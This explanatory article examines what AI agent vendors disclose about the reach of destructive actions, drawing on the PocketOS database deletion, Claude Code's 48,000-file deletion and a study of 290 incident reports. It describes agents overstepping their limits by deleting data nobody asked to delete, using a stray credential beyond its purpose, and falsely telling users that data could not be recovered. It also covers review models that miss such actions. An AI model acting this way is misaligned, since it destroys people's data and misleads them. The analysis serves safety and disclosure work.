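# What AI agent vendors must disclose to customers about the reach of destructive actions

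## How can an AI agent destroy more than its task requires?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, call online services or take other actions. Some of those actions are destructive, meaning that they delete, overwrite or disable something, and they may be hard or impossible to undo. Agents sometimes take destructive actions that nobody asked for, on data unrelated to the task. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The risk extends beyond programmers. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season of television.

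An agent's vendor is the company that sells or supplies it. The deployer is the customer who decides to use the agent and sets what it may access. A vendor's disclosures are the information it gives about risk, whether in documents, labels, warnings, prompts or contract terms. For destructive actions, the most important thing to disclose is the agent's reach, which engineers also call its "blast radius". Reach means everything the agent could change or destroy, whatever its task, with the tools and credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system) available to it. The law determines what vendors must tell deployers about reach, but judging whether telling them does any good takes evidence. The answers to both questions depend on how an agent comes to have so much reach.

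### The loop

A chatbot produces text, and its reader has to do the rest. Willison recalls in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that people used to ask ChatGPT for code and then had to run and test it themselves. Coding agents now also run and test the code.

An AI agent carries out a task in a loop. The deployer types the task, and software around the model sends it to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model generates a request to use one of the tools, for example to open a file or run a command. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates its next request. The loop ends when the model generates a final answer or somebody stops it.

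The model acts only through the surrounding software, so a vendor who wants a firm check has to put it there. The software can refuse certain commands outright, or pause and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the next action. A written rule for the model, such as "Never delete anything without asking", makes an unwanted deletion less likely but can't block it if the model generates the request anyway.

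The loop also explains how an agent can go beyond its task. An error message goes back to the model like any other result, and the model generates another way to reach the goal, which may involve files and systems that nobody mentioned. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article for the cloud company Railway, Abdelwahab writes that an agent follows what people ask of it less closely than a person would, and that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. These are one company's impressions, written without data in the week of an embarrassing incident, though they fit the incident well.

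### Where reach comes from

A tool that only reads a calendar can do little harm, but an agent that can run commands on the command line can start almost any program the user could, including programs that send instructions to services elsewhere on the internet. This means the agent doesn't need a dedicated database-deletion tool to delete a database.

To act on an online service, an agent needs a credential. These services accept instructions from other programs through an application programming interface, or API, and the calling program sends a token to prove it is authorised. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* likens the token to a digital key. Deployers deliberately give the agent some tokens. Others are left in configuration files and old scripts, where an agent that searches the disk can read them. The service checks the token but has no information about the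 purpose of the request. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's API honoured an agent's request just as it would have honoured one from a person's command line or an automated build.

An agent's reach also includes everything the key gives access to, which may be one test project or every system a company runs. This reach can grow without anyone choosing it, because a deployer can let an agent run commands without having listed the keys on the machine, and can create a key without knowing everything it gives access to.

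### Who knows what

The model developer trains the model and can test before release how often it exceeds its instructions, but cannot see what a particular customer keeps on disk. The agent vendor builds the software around the model. The vendor may also be the developer, as Anthropic is for Claude Code, or a different firm, such as the maker of the code editor Cursor, which runs on models from Anthropic and others. The vendor knows which of its safeguards are program code and which are only instructions to the model. It also knows what the default settings allow, and it receives the complaints when something goes wrong.

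A cloud provider such as Railway rents out the servers and storage. It knows exactly what each token can do, whether a customer can reverse a deletion, and where the backups are stored. It may not be involved in selling the agent, and may not be able to tell when a request comes from one.

The deployer knows which data its business cannot do without, and it is the only party that can search its own machines for stray tokens, though it may not have done so. The people whose data is at stake usually chose neither the agent nor the cloud provider and may never have heard of either.

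No single party in this chain knows an agent's full reach. The vendor knows the agent, the provider knows the token, and the deployer knows where the token is stored, but an ordinary sale makes nobody responsible for combining what they know. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* similarly says that each tool in the stack relied on someone else to catch mistakes. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a product to fill this gap, but the case it describes supports the conclusion.

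### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live database those companies depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway published its own account within the week.

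The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. There it ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not explain further. The agent responded by trying to delete a Railway volume, which is a unit of disk storage. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

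All of this rests on Crane's account, except that Railway confirms the agent found the token on the user's own machine. Crane later showed ServiceNow, on screen, the rules file, the file containing the token, the session log and the deletion event in Railway's dashboard. This is the closest thing to outside corroboration, but ServiceNow has an interest in the matter, and its written article does not reproduce the log.

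Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single request containing the command volumeDelete and the ID of a volume that held production data. The API ran the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation, and Crane says it took nine seconds.

The two companies agree on this part, but Abdelwahab describes a difference that Crane's post does not mention. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, which had no such delay.

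Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token had so much power. Crane wrote that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full control, and that Railway's token-creation page did not warn of this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project (which a customer can narrow to one environment), and that PocketOS's token was of the widest kind. Railway is better placed to know what tokens it issues, but the description of these three types includes no way to let a token add a domain without also letting it delete a volume. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a carefully chosen project token might have let the agent delete the production volume. Abdelwahab also concedes that the token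 page did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the job required.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and Crane found in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored its service from the newest copy he could find elsewhere, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

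On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, though early coverage, such as the same site's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), had treated the last three months of data as lost. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, put the restoration at 30 minutes, counted from when the two men got in touch. More than 30 hours after the deletion,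 Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had not known what the token could destroy or, after the deletion, that copies survived.

### What the companies and the founder said

Much of the publicity came from what Crane calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards from the conversation. Live Science points out that it may read like remorse without reflecting any understanding, and Futurism judged Crane's story not wholly reliable because it relied on this explanation. The explanation is more useful as a record of the rules. The rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of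 code, unless the user asks for them. A call to a cloud provider's API is not a git command, but the deletion clearly went against the spirit of the rule. ServiceNow says the project's rules file contained a broader ban on destructive commands. In either case, the rules were only text for the model to read, and they did not stop the request from going through.

Crane blamed both suppliers, Railway somewhat more than Cursor. He quoted Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that could stop actions "that could alter or destroy production environments", and wrote that a member of Cursor's team had admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent to read-only work. There is little other information about Cursor's side. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware, reporting after the recovery, had seen no statement from either.

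Crane quotes Cooper as first replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". In a statement to Leib a few days later, Cooper placed more responsibility on the customer, saying that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old part of the API that lacked the 48-hour delay on deletions. By then Railway had added that delay to deletions through the API, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

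PocketOS was also partly responsible. Priebe (2026), in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, written for the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, counts four failures. Three concern Railway: the token's excessive permissions, the missing confirmation step, and the backups stored with the data. The fourth is that whoever configured the agent did not require a person's approval before irreversible commands. Priebe also wrongly calls the request unauthenticated; it worked because it carried a valid token. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as both the deployer and a harmed party. Legal liability for such a loss is a separate matter, though Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post.

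"I thought we were protected", Crane told ABC News. Before 24 April, Anthropic, Cursor and Railway each knew something relevant to whether he was. Anthropic could have told PocketOS how often its model, when blocked, takes a destructive step that nobody requested. Cursor could have explained which of its guardrails would stop a call to an outside service and which were only instructions to the model. Railway could have stated on the page where Crane created his token that the token could delete production volumes and that the dashboard's 48-hour period did not apply.

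Crane said after the loss, when it was easy to say, that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. Railway's documentation already included the warning about backups, but it changed nothing. Other customers seem to have been no better prepared. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread that sungkhum started after reading Crane's post, one customer reported having only just added a further safeguard to the standard backups. What would each of these companies have had to tell PocketOS, and how and when, for Crane to have acted differently?

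## What would a customer need to be told?

A general disclosure has to draw on a wide record of failures. One based only on PocketOS would warn about tokens and cloud backups, which would not help a customer whose agent empties a folder on a laptop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents the first systematic record, compiled from 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files.

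### The 290 reports

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where programmers file complaints about software, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

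In 158 of the reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a working attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any damage from it. The harm figures cover the first two groups, 207 reports in total, and each percentage excludes reports without the relevant information.

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaks of secrets such as passwords at 17%. In 42% of cases the harm went beyond the project folder, where the user had started the agent, and affected system files, personal files or secrets. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

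A report could have more than one cause. The software around the model was a cause in 218 of the 290 reports, and the model itself in 168. The user's handling of approval prompts was a cause in 105, usually because the user had switched the prompts off.

These reports don't give a failure rate, because that requires a count of all the sessions in which agents worked on files, and people don't post about the ones that went well. The sample is also skewed. Someone who loses their home directory, the folder that holds their personal files, is more likely to write about it than someone who restores a file in a minute, so the 40% is probably too high for destructive errors in general. Victims also can't report damage they haven't noticed, which may partly explain why users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28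 about Copilot don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since it may have more users or users who complain more publicly.

The reports are better evidence of how agents fail, and from that it is possible to work out what a customer would need to know:

1. What the agent can reach with its default settings.
2. What it can do there, such as read, add, overwrite or delete.
3. Which of those actions somebody can undo, and who that is.
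4. How the agent is known to fail, and how often.
5. Which safeguards the software enforces, and which are only instructions to the model.
6. What each setting changes.

### Reach and operations

A customer would need to be told about reach first, because of the 42%. Someone who starts an agent in a project folder may reasonably assume it will stay there. Zhong and colleagues recorded the default rules of six coding agents in spring 2026, and the rules differ a good deal.

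| Agent | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | Off unless turned on |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | On, but can fall back |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | Off unless turned on |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On, but can fall back |
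| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | Off unless turned on |

A customer who read only the two middle columns would misjudge the reach of most of these products. The rules in those columns govern only the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, but an agent can also read, change or delete files by running commands. This gap appears in 77 of the reports. A sandbox protects against it by limiting the files that a command can touch, but four of the six agents had none running by default. Commands from those four could change anything the user's account could, though some commands triggered an approval prompt first.

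A folder can also be a poor boundary because it may contain links to files outside it. According to its developer, a project lost 48,000 files this way in September 2026. The developer's Reddit post is the only first-hand account and has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the most detail. The developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, then repair and test the copies without changing the originals. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location on the computer, in this case the live files. While clearing out the test environment, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to go. The other 48,218, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on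 your machine’* also reported, belonged to the live project.

"Works only in the test folder" would have described the agent's task accurately, but it would have been a dangerous way to describe what the agent could delete, because a folder can contain links to files outside it. A useful disclosure would have included whether the agent's software checks for such links before deleting a folder's contents.

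The operations need their own entry because "access" covers very different powers. A vendor might say an agent has write access whether it can only add files to a folder or can also replace existing ones, though the first is much safer. A warning only about deletion would leave out the largest group of reports, in which agents replaced working code with placeholders, cut files to zero bytes or replaced real data with generated data. These losses are easier to miss because the file is still there under the same name.

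### Who can undo the damage

Programmers often rely on Git, and many of the easy recoveries in the reports took a single Git command. But as Zhong and colleagues explain, Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include sensitive files and very large ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder within the project, where an agent can delete it.

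In the September incident, the list of file names survived, so Git could still display thousands of them, but the stored contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable and notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. Their criticism was reasonable, though advice to use Git would have been incomplete without advice to keep a copy on another machine.

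William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier in November. He asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. By the time he returned, the agent had deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported. The agent told him that the files could not be restored, in a message that PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces in Polish. This was wrong, because Dropbox, the online storage service, had kept earlier versions, and Baude recovered everything. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that the agent could not reach this version history. The Claude model and interface Baude used are not public, so it's unclear whether a different setting would have prevented the deletion.

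PocketOS, too, spent more than a day believing that data was lost when a copy existed. Neither customer could learn from the agent what was recoverable, and agents can't even be relied on to say whether anything has gone wrong. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% its messages gave a false account of events.

The vendor has to tell customers in advance which actions its product can reverse, for how long, and whether the agent could destroy the means of reversing them. Some products and research systems hold changes back until the user accepts them. If a product doesn't, the customer needs to know that recovery depends entirely on copies kept elsewhere. The vendor can also list the kinds of data that its undo feature doesn't cover.

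### How agents fail, and how often

A general statement that "AI can make mistakes" gives a customer nothing to act on, whereas the reports describe specific failures. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive or rename. In 50, it understood the task but applied it too widely. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 27, it misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" without marking the character as plain text, and deleted the user's home directory instead because the tilde is shorthand for that directory.

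Some failures recur in ways a customer could plan for. The September deletion happened during a clean-up of temporary material, and one in August seems to have as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent in the August case mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. A customer who knew that clean-up was a weak point could delete temporary files by hand and leave the rest of the job to the agent.

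How much trouble that is worth depends on the rate. Take an invented example. A company has 50 developers, each of whom runs 20 agent sessions a week for 50 weeks a year:

- 50 × 20 × 50 = 50,000 sessions a year
- at one destructive error per 10,000 sessions, 5 errors a year
- if the 40% share held, 2 unrecoverable errors a year

The company can supply most of this itself. It knows how many developers it has and what a lost database would cost, and it can count its developers' sessions. The 40% comes from a skewed sample, but the company can get a better figure by testing its own backups.

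The company doesn't know the error rate, and its expected losses depend heavily on it. At one error per 1,000 sessions, it should expect 50 errors and 20 permanent losses a year, which might be reason enough not to buy the product. At one per 100,000, it should expect one error every two years. Learning the true rate from experience would be slow and could involve permanent losses. Even at the assumed rate of one in 10,000, the company has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors in its first four weeks, and could easily conclude that the agent is safe. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 sessions in a row without an error, or 30 weeks of work by all 50 developers. A company with five developers would need about six years, which is longer than it would keep using the same product.

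Only the vendor, sometimes with the model's developer, can supply this number. It can pool sessions from all its customers, and before release it can run the agent many thousands of times on disposable machines and compare the files before and after each run. The vendor needs such tests as well as customers' logs, because a log records the agent's commands but not whether the customer wanted a file that one of them destroyed. The vendor would also have to state the conditions under which it measured the rate, including the model version, the settings, the kind of task and what it counted as an error. A rate measured on small coding exercises might be far too low for an agent that manages servers.

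### Safeguards and settings

The reports give good reason to separate software controls from instructions. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow a user's instruction. Sometimes it generated the forbidden action anyway. In 28 cases the instruction was no longer in the model's input, because the software condenses a long session to make it fit and can drop a rule given at the start. Customers are unlikely to guess that a rule that worked for the first hour may be gone by the third, and a model that follows instructions more reliably wouldn't solve this problem.

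In September the instruction to leave the originals alone failed for another reason. The agent was deleting what it had treated as test folders, so a rule about the originals did not stop it. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the model disregarded the instruction.

Software controls are firmer, but "enforced by software" is still too vague. Many agents use a filter that compares the text of each command with a list of patterns. A filter can block "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, but allow a line of Python that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues found this sort of weakness in 52 reports. Codex had 120 default rules and VS Code Copilot had 122. A vendor could truthfully advertise more than a hundred protections, but a customer couldn't tell from that number whether a deletion would get through. For each safeguard, the customer needs to know whether it prevents a result,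 such as any change to a given folder, or only blocks certain ways of causing it.

Sandboxes limit the effects of an agent's actions, but they still appear in 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and the agent's software then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Users who kept seeing this offer eventually turned the sandbox off. A sandbox that includes the project folder also doesn't protect the project itself.

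The disclosure should cover settings because customers change them, often for good reasons and without seeing the consequences. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode". One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Cursor could have stated next to the switch that turning protection off would expose every file in the project to deletion until the user turned it back on.

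Some changes may come from the product rather than the customer. In August a developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion, and *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware) reported that an automatic switch to another model may have contributed. If a product can change models mid-session, an error rate measured on one model no longer describes what the customer is using.

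### Labels that software can read

Few people will read six items for every tool an agent uses, and an agent may pick up new tools after the customer has agreed to its terms. Part of the disclosure could instead go to the agent's software, which could use it to determine when to stop and ask. The most developed attempt at this is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, such as email search or file deletion, and a program on the agent's side, called a client, passes the list to the model. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool.

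| Annotation | What "yes" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not only add | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

By default, a client should assume that a tool can do damage if its developer leaves the annotations blank, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained on the project's blog in March. The client might then let a read-only tool run freely and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one.

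A server's developer writes the labels, and nobody has to check them, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information that it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This caution makes sense because labeling a destructive tool "read-only" removes a prompt that might have saved the data, which is much worse than the unnecessary prompt a user sees when a harmless tool is labeled "destructive".

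Even accurate annotations would cover only a small part of what a customer needs, because they describe operations and include almost nothing about reach or recovery. A tool that deletes one calendar entry and a tool that deletes a production database would both be labeled "destructive", whatever credentials they used and whether or not a backup existed. In March, many servers had no annotations, and no MCP client displayed them in its approval prompts. Model Context Protocol advises developers to rely on sandboxes and network controls for firm guarantees.

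If authors don't label their tools, software might work out the consequences from the descriptions. Yan (2026) tested this in August in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool by what it could do, such as delete, send or spend, and a language model then did the same from the tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model matched the human labels exactly for 69% of tools and got the main action right for 90%.

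That is better than simpler methods. On all 120 tools, a search for words such as "delete" found the main action 78% of the time. But the remaining errors matter more in a safeguard than they would in a catalogue. When Yan simulated a user who forbids one kind of action, the labels failed to stop 14% of the tools of that kind. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

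Yan tested only honest descriptions, and the three people whose labels set the standard never ran the tools or looked at their code. If a description failed to mention that a tool deletes files, the human and model labels could agree and both be wrong.

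## What do vendors disclose now?

Customers today can find few of those six items for most agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025, and the largest gaps were in safety. Coding agents tend to be better documented. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code covers some of the six items in detail, though deployers have to read much of it to find them.

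### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates with AI research tools. They kept products that work with little supervision, can change things outside the chat window, do general-purpose work and need no programming to set up. Each product also had to be widely searched for, or come from a large or otherwise significant developer. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields per agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a colleague checked each entry. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

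Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks a developer evaluated, the results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. That makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries (56%). For the Index's other fields, the share was 8%. Business platforms had the highest share of missing safety entries (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat products (44%).

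Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a report on safety tests that a laboratory publishes with a new model or product. For 25 of the 30, the developer had published no internal safety results. Business vendors more often pointed to certificates such as SOC 2. That certificate covers how a company protects its customers' data and doesn't show how often an agent deletes the wrong records.

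The Index also found limited documentation of approval and containment. Three command-line agents prompted users to confirm sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents did so only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and Perplexity's Comet browser did not do so once a task had begun. Nine of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox. Others may have had one that their developers didn't describe, so the Index measures disclosure rather than safety.

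Even a complete entry can leave a deployer badly informed. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Its "risks evaluated" field points to a section on misuse in a model's system card, but misuse is a different problem from accidental deletion. The only incident the entry lists is an espionage campaign. By then at least two developers had reported that Claude Code had wiped their personal files, according to *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a list by Adversa AI, which sells agent security. The entry also repeats Anthropic's assurance that Claude Code can change files only inside the folder where the user launched it. Zhong and colleagues found that this wasn't true of commands, which ran without a sandbox unless the user turned one on.

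None of the 45 fields in the AI Agent Index covers whether a customer can undo what an agent does. The Index also omits Cursor and Replit's agent, which were both involved in well-known deletions. Both were among the 95 candidates, but the rule against coding-only products probably excluded them. In June 2026 the Index's website still carried the 2025 edition.

### What users see and what they can take back

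In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the permission controls of five products for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026): the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent) and Codex. For each product, they opened a new account, granted access to something such as a mailbox or folder where the product allowed it, and gave the agent a task under every available setting. They then revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

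Some controls did not work as their labels suggested. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the software had marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft is harmless, but a deployer who sees "Needs approval" next to a more dangerous tool has good reason to assume that the tool will not act without approval.

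When Claude Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its notice implied that the permission would end when the user began a new task. New tasks did start without the permission, but the old task stayed in the history and kept it if the user reopened that task. The researchers found no way to revoke the permission within the app, so users had to rely on the operating system's controls or uninstall the program.

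ChatGPT's chat mode required the user's approval for every action that a permission covered. Agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permissions to set, and the agent accessed Gmail without asking. The same account could therefore have very different reach depending on the mode. Michael and Roesner also cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found missing or deceptive options for revoking access, and agents with broader access than users had approved.

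Michael and Roesner compared these products with 21 research designs from 2024 to 2026. Twelve of the designs enforce permissions predictably, either through ordinary program code or by asking the user. MiniScope, for example, calculates the smallest set of permissions that a task needs, which would limit an agent's reach before it starts. The five products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by another AI model, over which users had little control. Most of the products let users edit permissions later, despite Cowork's flaw, but only six of the 21 designs clearly did. A deployer needs both predictable enforcement and permissions that can be edited later. No product or design in the survey fully combined predictable enforcement, little effort for the user and formally defined rules.

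### Default access

Claude Code's default changed within months. Zhong and colleagues recorded that in spring 2026 it prompted users for approval before writing to a file. Anthropic had by then built an alternative, auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a research preview that users had to turn on. By 23 September it was the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. By 24 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations set up for US health-privacy rules.

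In auto mode the agent edits most files in the project folder without asking the user and without review by the second model. Anyone who still relied on the spring default would be wrong about whether the agent asks before making these edits. Claude Code announces the change with a notice and a link to the documentation at the start of the first session that opens in auto mode by default. In a terminal the notice appears once. In a company, the developer who sees it may not be the person who approved the tool.

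The September documentation summarised the main modes in a table, shortened here:

| Mode | What runs without asking | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits, common file commands | Code the user is reviewing |
| Auto | Everything, with background checks | Long tasks |
| Bypass permissions | Everything | Isolated machines only |

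This is close to what a deployer needs and short enough to read, but its weak point is the phrase "common file commands". Anthropic's examples in the table were commands for creating, moving and copying files, followed by "etc." The fuller description in the November version also lists rm and rmdir, which delete files and folders. Someone who read only the table would not learn that "accept edits" mode can let an agent delete files in the project without a permission prompt.

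Other vendors have different defaults. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 21 products as of April 2026, using vendors' documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports. It describes Codex as running in a container with no network access, which it considers safe but obstructive. With that restriction in force, an agent couldn't have sent the request that deleted PocketOS's database. In June 2025, Cursor had settings to protect against file deletion and changes outside the project, but Adversa AI reports that they were off by default. It also reports that users learned of them on a forum, after one user had lost everything on a computer.

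Replit sells a coding agent and also runs the software its customers build. In July 2025, its agent wiped a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community, during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during development work. Adversa AI reports that Replit afterwards began to offer separate databases for development and production. This reduced what an agent could reach, which a better warning would not have done.

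### Reversibility

SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, also had to find out whether the deletion was permanent. The agent generated a message that rollback was impossible, but according to Adversa AI, Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked. Replit could have stated beside the database which deletions its rollback feature covered.

Anthropic's permission documentation mentions recovery mostly in passing. It suggests that people who use "accept edits" review the changes afterwards in their editor or with Git, which helps only with files that Git tracks. It also describes how Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes before a command that would discard them, then passes the result to the second model to help it decide whether to block the command. The same information would be valuable to a person facing an approval prompt, because Git could not restore those changes.

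### Failure rates

Anthropic has published one failure rate that bears directly on destructive actions, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated article from the first half of 2026. Its engineers ran auto mode's checks on 52 real actions, taken from employees' sessions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checks let 17% through, or about nine. They also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

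In the article, Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the second model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to "clean up" as permission for a drastic step.

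With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. It is also not the rate that a deployer needs in order to estimate losses, because it starts from actions that have already gone too far. Suppose the agent attempts one such action in every 1,000 sessions:

- 1 attempt per 1,000 sessions × 17% missed = 1 harmful action in about 5,900 sessions
- at 1 attempt per 100,000 sessions, 1 harmful action in about 590,000

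The article doesn't give the number of sessions that produced the 52 actions, so a reader can't tell which of these invented cases is closer to the truth. The figure is also dated, because the second model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the engineers measured it, and by 24 November the default was Claude Sonnet 5. The documentation's description of auto mode warns that it "does not guarantee safety" but gives no number. The 17% figure is in a separate article that the documentation links to.

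### Limits that software enforces

Anthropic's most informative disclosure is about the difference between a firm limit and an instruction. If a user types "don't push" (don't upload code), auto mode's second model treats this as a reason to block the action. But Anthropic adds in its November documentation that the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and that a user who wants a hard guarantee should write a "deny rule", which the software checks. This directly warns customers about the failure in 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

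The documentation is similarly specific about one of Claude Code's own safeguards, a check for commands that would delete a home directory or another critical folder. Anthropic says the check can miss some commands and covers only rm and rmdir, so other programs can delete the same folders. It recommends a sandbox for firmer protection but notes that a command inside the sandbox can still delete the project folder. A deployer who read all of this would understand the product's limits well, but the information is spread over a page of several thousand words, much of it about version numbers and exceptions.

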